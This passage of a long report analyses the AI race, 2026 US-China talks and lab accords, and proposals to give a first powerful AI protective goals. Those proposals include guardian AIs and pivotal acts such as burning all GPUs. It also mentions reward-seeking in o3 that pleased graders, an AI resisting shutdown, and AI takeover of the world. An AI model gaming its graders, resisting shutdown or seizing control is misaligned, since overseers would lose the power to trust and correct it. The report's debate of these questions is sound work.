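- A delay that cannot last forever is pointless. She thought this treated a limited amount of time as if it were none.

She also gave an example in which slowing down is the better choice even against an opponent who puts everything into speed. The example assumes that unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and that putting all your effort into safety guarantees that you lose the race, but that half of the benefit of your safety work reaches your opponent. Under these assumptions, making your opponent's AI much safer is worth more than your chance of winning with an unsafe one. The result depends on the opponent using your work, which a careless one may not do.

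The historical examples show that economic pressure does not make every technology inevitable. They are less reassuring about AI, because human cloning and strep A vaccines never offered the prospect of military power for a country or a large share of the economy for a company. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Grace counts non-proliferation as a success, and it has kept most countries from getting the weapons, but the countries that already had them built more.

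### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement can change a race by reassuring each side that the other has stopped, or by penalizing a side that continues. Grace's payoffs show when each is needed. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player prefers to wait as long as the other does, so reassurance is enough. If it is 20%, a player gains 5 by building alone, so an agreement would need a penalty larger than 5.

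In either case each side has to be able to detect cheating. The philosopher David Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American military might prevent the creation of advanced AI. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an early LessWrong discussion, includes Chalmers's account and a scene from a commenter's book. In the scene, an American president considers letting America and China monitor each other's AI projects, but gives up the idea because each side could show the other a fake project and hide the real one, which needs only twenty software engineers. The original poster agreed that limits on AI would be much harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons.

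Verification looks more feasible now that the leading developers depend on enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than twenty engineers. Inspectors would have to establish where the advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them to train a more capable model, and whether either side has undeclared sites. One approach, inference-only verification, checks that chips are running existing models rather than training new ones. The two overlap, because much of training by reinforcement learning consists of running a model on tasks.

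Better algorithms are even harder to inspect. They can reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a data centre that is too small to be dangerous when the parties sign an agreement may become dangerous later. A few researchers could also memorise such an algorithm and take it out of an inspected laboratory. An agreement that covered chips but not research would therefore become weaker every year.

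### The plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most detailed attempt at such an agreement. It is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alexander described it as a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins when the United States and China, and in practice everyone else, agree to temporarily pause research on more capable AI. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs, probably with something like inference-only verification. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would later move slowly towards superintelligence while being transparent about everything except the numbers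 that make up their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to arms control, since each country could take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

The AI Futures Project considered and rejected a complete and permanent pause. It expects such a pause to collapse within a few years or decades, possibly when relations between countries are worse. No pause can stop every secret project, and the danger that one succeeds grows with time.

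Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to the plan itself. The deal would stop progress in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, AI could improve itself much faster than it could have without the deal. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so research would resume at about ten times its earlier pace if the deal ended in 2033, and about a hundred times if it ended in 2040.

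The extra computing could also help researchers make AI safer, and stopping computing growth would remove much of what makes the deal attractive. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a slowdown with extremely rapid economic growth, in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Forethought's objection is strongest if the deal is likely to fail late. If it collapsed after one year, there would be less unused computing, but safety research would also have had less time to make progress.

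The plan's timetable may be out of date. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown, so a pause that started around 2030 would probably come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with many others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also called for a halt. The Statement sets conditions for ending the ban instead of a date, which avoids a timetable that new forecasts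 could make outdated. But it is a petition, and does not explain who would verify the ban or punish anyone who broke it.

### What governments and companies have put in writing

The agreements that the two governments and the leading companies reached in 2026 cover talks and audits but do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman said they had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Both governments put this in writing in September, during Xi's state visit to the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They establish a dialogue "to exchange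 views on risks and benefits", schedule the next exchange for November at the latest, and promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

A channel like this could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not tell either government whether the other was training a more dangerous model, so it would do little to give Grace's players the reassurance they need. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in July that the dialogue should stay modest, with technical experts exchanging good practice on shared problems such as cybersecurity and unreliable AI, and without negotiating anything like an arms-control treaty. This is easier to achieve than the AI Futures Project's plan and might build some of the trust and expertise that plan requires, but it would not change the incentives to race.

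On 29 September, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It has no penalties. Judging by Gan's model, the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. That would make the audits harder to avoid, but it would not change the reward for finishing first unless the accord also limited speed.

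Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is still only an aim. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek agreement on four points:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
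- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The four points include no limit on self-improvement, though the first could justify one if people could no longer step in. Independent checks would matter most to a later agreement on the pace of research, because inspectors who already had access to the leading laboratories could more easily tell whether research had stopped.

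Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles to the compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If the G20 talks drag on, Britain could spend longer without an international agreement or a law of its own.

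## The case for giving the first such system protective goals

If no agreement stops the race to build very powerful AI, somebody will probably win it. The case for protective goals rests on three conditions:

1. Somebody will build a really powerful optimization process.
2. The first one will gain a decisive lead.
3. It will keep the goals it starts with.

If all three hold, the first system's goals will determine what happens afterwards, including whether anyone can build a second. A system that was merely harmless would not use its lead to stop somebody else from later building a dangerous one. The first system's builders should therefore also give it the goal of protecting people from later systems. This assumes that they can give a system the goals they choose, which developers cannot yet do reliably.

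### Decisive leads and singletons

A developer that used a decisive lead to stop every rival would create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced. A machine that guaranteed security and otherwise left people alone could fill the role almost unnoticed.

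Bostrom saw a singleton's ability to end arms races as a reason to want one, since independent powers may be unable to end them. He also worried that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of that can happen if the whole world makes the same mistake, and good enough surveillance might make the mistake permanent.

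He thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into ever larger groups. The second condition is much harder to meet, because it requires the first system to gain the lead.

A four-month lead, like the one the best closed models have over open ones, could stay trivial or become decisive, depending on the returns in the growth equation. If two of the equation's example systems each have a rival four months behind on the same curve, the leader with returns of 0.5 is only about 2% more able than its rival in year ten. With returns of 2, the leader is 7% more able in year five, 33% more able in year nine, and more than four times as able five weeks before the end of year ten. No real system would follow that curve all the way. Stopping a rival would also take time and some way to reach its computers, however able the leader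 is.

### If nobody else would build it, or its goals drift

The first condition depends partly on what people who accept the argument do. If nobody else were going to build such a system, a group that built one for protection would create the danger it feared, so the argument would give no reason to build one. It would still be useful advice to anyone who built one anyway.

If the third condition fails, protection becomes less valuable the longer it has to last. A system whose goals have a 0.1% chance of going wrong each year has about an 18% chance of them going wrong within 200 years. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance over 200 years is about 87%. A system that does one job in a month and is then switched off has far less time to change. Builders who expected goals to drift would therefore have reason to prefer brief uses of AI, or a system that people could still correct.

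People have proposed three main designs, which differ in how long the goals must last and how much the builders must get right.

| Design | How long its goals must last | What its builders must get right | What a serious mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Until people choose something to replace it | How to work out what people would want | An AI that imposes wishes people do not have |
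| Guardian | Decades or centuries | What to prevent, by what means, and when to give up power | A police force that nobody can remove |
| Pivotal act | One task | The task, its side effects and who gives the orders | A war, or a small group in control of the world |

### Acting on what people would want

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed leaving the choice of goals to humanity. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. An AI acting on "coherent extrapolated volition" would apply this reasoning to everyone. It would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those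 wishes agreed.

Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about, because Yudkowsky trusted a warning from people's wiser selves more than an incomprehensible instruction. While writing the paper, he began to doubt these rules, because if the system had to find a compromise before changing its own rules, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt forever.

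Yudkowsky argued for the proposal on the grounds that programmers have no special right to decide for everyone, and that their moral views may be wrong in ways later generations will find appalling, as people now find slavery. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. He imagined competent al-Qaeda programmers, terrified of making a mistake, asking themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, but they could tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the calculation. Yudkowsky concluded that he should take the same advice.

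The plan includes several provisions for the designers' mistakes:

- **Replacement.** The AI would first work out what process people would want to run in its place. If they would rather have no such AI, it would shut down.
- **A Last Judge.** Before the final launch, one person might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.
- **An off switch.** The programmers could stop the AI before that point but could not adjust its conclusions, since that would amount to taking over the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not."
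- **A limit on retries.** If the first definition of what people want gave a bad result, the programmers could try others, up to about three in total. Choosing among three gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future.

The Last Judge would find it very hard to tell whether a future was good. Yudkowsky expected even a good future to horrify people today, just as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800, so the Judge's horror would be poor evidence that something had gone wrong. Approval might also be poor evidence if the AI had learned to please whoever graded it, as o3 seems to have done in one training run. The AI might then describe a future the Judge would like instead of the one it would bring about.

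A reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that a majority could overrule rights that ought to be inalienable. Yudkowsky agreed that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, and called this "a real possibility". But he refused to add a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality. He guessed that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

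He also rejected giving each person a separate AI that followed only that person's wishes. A collective system could decide to become an individual one, but separate systems would have no way to redesign the rules between them, so the programmers would have to get those rules permanently right on the first attempt. They would also have to decide how to treat infants, whose present wishes may not include growing up. These are good reasons for caution about fixed rules, but the excluded 20% would still have little protection beyond the Judge's veto.

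Under this plan, the AI would stop rival systems without being instructed to, because nearly everyone wants to live, which makes protection from a lethal AI one of the things people are most likely to agree on. If the AI found no agreement and shut down, its builders would lose their lead and, as Hibbard objected, other people could still build something worse.

Yudkowsky later set a stricter condition for using the idea. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals, and no current developer meets that condition.

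### A guardian that buys time

A guardian would have the narrower job of keeping dangerous AI from appearing while people work out what they want. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a post on an AI discussion forum, suggests a "shield AI" that values keeping the world roughly as it is. It would find and destroy AIs that were growing too powerful too quickly. Its builders would forbid it to take more than a set amount of each of several thousand resources.

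Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gives a fuller design. The nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- not changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence;
- preventing technologies that would threaten its work;
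- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- doing nothing that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- listening to thoughtful people who believe it is misinterpreting its goals;
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel had criticised the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" a year earlier, and he found his own proposal odious. He compared it to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary. He argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that governments are too slow to watch them all. He did not want to limit technology permanently, though his article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence for ever.

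Goertzel's case depends on a nanny being much easier to build than a superintelligence with safe goals. *Nanny AI*, a short wiki entry, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, because they thought a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel's partial answer was that a nanny that never redesigns itself does not have to keep its goals intact through thousands of redesigns, so it avoids much of the difficulty of trusting a successor.

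But Goertzel's list of goals supports Muehlhauser and Salamon. One goal is to avoid doing what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it, so the nanny has to predict what people would want if they knew more, which is the first step of extrapolated volition. Without that goal and the one about abolishing disease and scarcity, Goertzel's nanny would be closer to the shield. But the shield's builders would still have to define a dangerous AI and specify how much harm the shield may do to stop one.

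Goertzel also assumed that programmers would write the nanny's goals explicitly. He admitted that this might be harder with a system whose inner workings its designers understood poorly, such as one modelled closely on the brain. Today's language models are also poorly understood, so giving the system its goals, the easy part of his plan, has become harder since 2011.

He answered several objections about power:

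- **The builders might add a secret override.** Goertzel replied that anyone who suspected this might capture and torture them for the password, so they would have good reason not to. But they would be in the same danger if people wrongly suspected them, so this is a weak safeguard. His other suggestion, an open and international project, is better because outsiders could look for the override. However, countries that could cooperate that closely might also be able to enforce a pause without a nanny.
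- **The nanny might seize power for itself, as Omohundro's argument about drives suggests.** Goertzel thought this argument applied mainly to AIs competing with equals. That seems wrong, because Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off even when it has no competitors. The nanny would also have the goal of staying in charge for up to two centuries, so it would not need a drive to reach the same result.
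- **People might find a fatal flaw just after switching it on.** His whole reply to this was "Oops."

The last objection is the most serious. Goertzel hoped the nanny would listen to people who thought it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it could misunderstand that instruction too. The forum post on the shield describes another way to get stuck. If physics stops any AI from becoming much more powerful than the shield, people might never be able to build anything strong enough to remove it, even if they all agreed to and had a safe replacement ready.

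### A pivotal act

A third approach would use a limited AI for one job that changes the whole situation. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict, so that researchers cannot call a project pivotal just because it might help indirectly. Curing cancer does not count, and neither does proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, because a proof would not make it easier to build AI safely.

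One example would be copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them 10,000 times faster. They could do a century of work on safe goals in under four days. They might still fail, but they would no longer have to rush. A more direct example is an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable damage.

The builders would need to find a task big enough to make the world safe, yet narrow enough that an AI limited to it is much safer to build. Google Maps is safe but cannot do anything on that scale, and Yudkowsky came to doubt that any weak AI could. In a passage of his essay *AGI Ruin* quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argued that it takes great power to prevent any other AI from being built, and that no AI with that much power is weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. As an example of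 an act requiring such power, he gave burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

A reader commenting on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the team would do the day after its AI burned the chips. Every government would consider the team an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories and race harder than before. To prevent that, the AI would have to defeat every army or persuade every government, and the team would probably end up governing the world. An AI that could do this safely might be little easier to build than one with fully safe goals. Another reader agreed that burning the chips once would not be enough, and suggested machines that kept destroying new ones. The objection is weaker against copying researchers' minds, which does not require attacking anybody but would take extraordinary advances in brain science.

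The people giving the orders are another danger. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* warns that the programmers might be tempted to make themselves "God-Emperors". Outside overseers could face the same temptation, so the entry suggests that the AI should carry out a task only if both groups agree to it. Both groups must hold this veto in practice, because if the overseers could rebuild the system in a month to obey only them, the programmers' veto would protect people only until then.

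An AI following extrapolated volition would eventually need no operators, which would remove this temptation. A task-limited AI requires less technical skill from its builders than extrapolated volition does, but it depends more on their good character.

### Critch's objection to planning one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that unsafe AI must not be left uncontrolled, and he thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) argues that AI companies should not plan to do this to their rivals, because having such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out.

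He expects a plan like this to attract employees who are willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. As the staff grows and people leave for other companies, colleagues will start to distrust one another as well. If the company does get a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use the AI before rivals can defend themselves, when it most needs time to check that the AI is safe. Rivals will hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to get a powerful AI first.

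The plan would raise what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, because teams have more to fear from a rival that intends to destroy their computers. In their race model, doubling enmity can raise the chance of disaster in a two-team race from zero to 50%.

Critch thinks people reach the plan through a simple mistake. They reason that if the first safe AI leaves other projects running, one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe, so the first team must shut them down. He accepts the premise but points out that somebody else could shut them down. A company will probably develop AI with surprising abilities before it has a fully general AI, and it could show those abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate the technology.

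Defenders replied in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. One pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although everyone understands plagues and no huge industry depends on that research. The commenter thought that aiming to act alone made success many times more likely, even after allowing for rivals' reactions. Critch answered that the commenter was still paying too little attention to the harm done along the way. Others thought that companies already had so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter, which is right if enmity is already as high as it can be.

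Another commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a responsible team that gets the chance to do one should take it. Responsible teams would be happy for one another to succeed, so they would have no reason to race. This is Armstrong and colleagues' case of zero enmity, in which every team chooses total safety. But each team would have to trust the others' judgement about who is responsible and whether their AI is safe.

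In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions instead. For example, several states and companies could make the internet much more secure and install devices that disable computers running rogue AI. Each would act under its own laws, so no single company would change the world all at once.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He had chosen burning all GPUs as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He asked who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the authority in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. These questions are fair, but they apply equally to a single company acting alone. Critch's proposal at least allows some participants to object or withdraw before the system is complete.

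About a year after the original exchange, the commenter who had brought up virus research conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to restricting AI than expected. The talks and voluntary audits of 2026 continue that trend, but none limits how powerful a system anyone may build. Critch was right that outsiders would begin to help, but his critics can still point out that this help falls far short of a shutdown.

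### If several systems arrive together

If three developers reached the same level of AI within a few weeks of each other, with none holding a decisive lead, a goal of stopping all rivals could be worse than no protective goal. Any two shield AIs might attack each other because each would see the other growing quickly, even if neither threatened people. Developers planning a pivotal act would each have a reason to move first. Bostrom warned that creating a singleton by force can be costly and risky when opponents have significant power.

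Systems acting on extrapolated volition might conflict less, because they would all extrapolate from the same human race. Yudkowsky asked whether two projects, both cautious enough not to impose their own views, would have anything to fight over. He did not know, but thought the projects could agree not to care while they remained unsure. He also admitted that different starting definitions of what people want might lead two such systems to different final answers.

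The balance might not last. According to *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, an AI that takes over more of the internet and factories as it gets smarter will outgrow its rivals, and the first to reach a given size could eventually take over everything. The second condition would then be met, but later, and the winner might be the system most willing to grab resources. Such a takeover is less likely if the systems depend on trade with one another, or if people keep control of the factories and chips.

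In this situation, a protective goal would have to work through cooperation. A system could refuse to help anyone build a dangerous AI, warn people about any dangerous AI it discovered, and act against such AIs only under rules that the other developers and governments had accepted. This would fail if a single unsafe system could do fatal damage before the others responded. If the others could respond in time and enough of them enforced the rules, together they would form a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though no single developer had won the race.

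## What happened to the groups that set out to build safe AI first

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the first group to act on the idea that the first really powerful AI should be safe. It began by trying to speed AI up, then planned to build a safe AI, and now campaigns for everyone to stop. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders also took the danger seriously, have come much closer to building such a system.

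### How MIRI changed its plans

According to MIRI's website, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 he had realised that such an AI might not share human values, and most of the institute's research had moved to that problem.

Yudkowsky did not conclude that people should stop developing AI. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he put a minus sign next to regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology). MIRI now campaigns for something close to both policies.

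The institute planned to build the AI itself. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one, because "someone has to do it."

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, was less sure. In *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he described a compromise the two had reached over MIRI's bylaws. Under it, MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise people and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". He hoped MIRI would not have to build one, and noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of being first. He also thought the weakest step in the case for MIRI's work was the claim that research on Friendly AI was the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out well.

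Later that year Holden Karnofsky called a meeting with MIRI because he and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, kept concluding that its strategy was bad. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing safety results to another project just before it would otherwise destroy the world, because he thought developers had to design for safety from the start. He did not think the work had to happen "in MIRI's basement", but he thought it needed a project with people far more worried than those on any existing project.

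Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to be designed in from the start. He thought that the more safety research people did in advance, the later developers could add safety to a system. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous because it contained trained components whose workings nobody could see. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about a trained vision system, but not about learned processes that controlled how an AI modified itself. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, which trains entire systems whose workings nobody fully understands. Its approach can succeed only if Steinhardt was broadly right that safety can be added later.

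By 2017 MIRI was recommending something smaller than an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes. In *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), it reasoned backwards from a good long-run future:

1. People would need a stable period in which to work out what they wanted.
2. To get one, somebody first had to end the period of acute danger.
3. The likeliest way to do that was with an AI limited to a few science and engineering tasks, and with no more ability than those tasks required.
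4. Its builders would need a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety, and would have to understand what problem each part of the system was solving.

MIRI also wanted the builders to keep their research secret, put safety first and have trustworthy leaders. It later explained that managers without technical training must not be able to object if the technical leaders needed to delete the code. MIRI thought no existing project met all its conditions.

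That year MIRI also began looking for a new foundation for AI to replace gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through small repeated adjustments. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that MIRI started keeping much of its research confidential in 2018. Its annual spending rose from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $7.4 million in 2020.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders could not help find out because they had not seen most of the work.

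MIRI turned to public communication in 2023. It now calls stopping all AI development until somebody solves alignment the "only reasonable response", and admits that its own efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to work out in detail how to halt the development of superintelligence and to discuss this with policymakers. In December 2025 it tried to raise $6 million, enough to cover about 80 minutes of Anthropic's recent spending on computing. It received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

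### Whether MIRI meant to build the system itself

People who knew MIRI well disagree about how long it planned to build its own powerful AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. He remembered a plan to make technical progress, attract more people to the problem and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He saw a huge difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a powerful AI to use it to end the danger.

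Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered discussions there of pivotal acts such as melting all GPUs. When Taylor suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, the answer was that the act had to be much bigger. Taylor thought MIRI was at least encouraging others to consider such an act, but did not claim that MIRI definitely meant to carry one out. Taylor also thought the secrecy made MIRI's own ambitions hard to judge.

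Taylor and Soares had had a similar disagreement before. Taylor recalled Soares often saying that "we" must use an AI to design nanotechnology that could copy a human mind into a computer. Soares replied that "we" meant humanity rather than MIRI, and that this was only his best concrete idea and he was not very confident in it. Taylor answered that the original account had not specified which small group would act.

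The written record suggests that the plan changed. Until 2013, Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something very like it, building the AI. After some readers mistook the steps in the 2017 update for MIRI's own plan, MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that it was "not trying to develop AGI" and wanted to put other developers in a better position. This fits Habryka's memory of the later years. The confidential research leaves some doubt, though, and Habryka said he couldn't rule out that MIRI had planned to build such a system.

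### Wei Dai's five objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, had been arguing against the plan since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was bad even on what people knew at the time. Dai gave five reasons:

1. **Untested philosophy.** MIRI was relying on its own controversial account of what morality is. That would be unwise even if the technical problem turned out to be easy.
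2. **Hidden problems.** A small team could not be confident that it had found every danger. A cautious team would therefore never switch the AI on, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless.
3. **Concentrated power.** If everything else worked, a small group would at some point have the power to change or destroy the world.
4. **Lack of consent.** Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
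5. **Encouraging a race.** The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join in. It also made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

The second objection is the strongest. Dai compared the plan to cryptography, where researchers publish security proofs and the whole field has reasons to look for mistakes. Even so, people have sometimes discovered years later that a proof relied on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret on a harder problem would be much more likely to miss something. One reader said that if MIRI had checked its solution several times and settled on a sane and moral way to govern its use, it should go ahead. Dai replied that nobody seemed to have written down what that process would be, and that speed and secrecy made a good one implausible.

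Habryka gave MIRI credit for stopping when its confidential research did not work, as one of its supporters had predicted a careful team would. But MIRI had no finished AI to switch on. Giving up slow research is much easier than refusing to use a machine that seems to work while a rival is months behind, so we can learn little from this episode about what MIRI would have done in Dai's dilemma.

Dai preferred instead to make people more intelligent first. Cloning or embryo selection might produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and they could work on safe AI as adults. In the meantime, people would try to delay all significant AI projects. The delay would have had to be very long. The first children of a programme started in 2013 would be about twelve now, and AI may be able to replace the best human researchers next year.

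### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side in the comments. He described his reply as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy.

Byrnes answered the fifth objection by separating Yudkowsky's attempt to build Friendly AI from his warnings about how important and dangerous powerful AI would be. Byrnes thought the warnings probably brought AI sooner, though they also helped create the field of AI safety. He doubted that the plan to build Friendly AI had much effect. He guessed that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief founder, expected MIRI to fail and saw no reason to race it.

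Byrnes accepted that the other four objections described serious problems, but thought any project to build superintelligence would share them. In his view, an international project would also rely on doubtful philosophy, overlook hidden problems and give somebody enormous power. He said supporters had always known that MIRI's plan was very bad, and had backed it because they thought every other plan was worse. He therefore wanted Dai to compare it with a specific alternative.

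He doubted that intelligence enhancement would help much. Today's geniuses have done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, so a world with more of them might reach the same disaster sooner. Selecting embryos for good judgement as well as intelligence would require science that does not exist yet.

Byrnes was right to ask for a comparison. But he answered the objection about consent by arguing that a more democratic project would not produce a better outcome. People can object to a group risking their lives without permission even if nobody else would do better. He also left part of the fifth objection unanswered. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of regulation in 2001, which somewhat supports Dai's complaint that the plan left less room for people who wanted to stop AI.

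### What the laboratories promised

Dai traces DeepMind partly to Yudkowsky. Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel before Legg co-founded the company in 2010. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. But DeepMind's stated aim was to "solve intelligence", and its founders did not present it as a safety project. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board.

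OpenAI was closer to the argument in this report. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to work at the cutting edge because safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

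In the charter, OpenAI also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Some forecasters now think AGI is about that close, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it is still competing with Anthropic.

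Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them. It said it did not want to speed up AI capabilities progress, and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 to use it for safety research. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic called its position "a calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway. It conceded that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by autumn 2026.

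The bet has brought benefits. Højmark and colleagues could study reward-seeking in o3 only because OpenAI had kept earlier versions of it. Researchers limited to weaker open models might have missed the effect, since it did not appear in Olmo 3. But the laboratories' research has not yet produced a reliable way to choose a system's goals, and each laboratory's new models also give its rivals something to catch up with.

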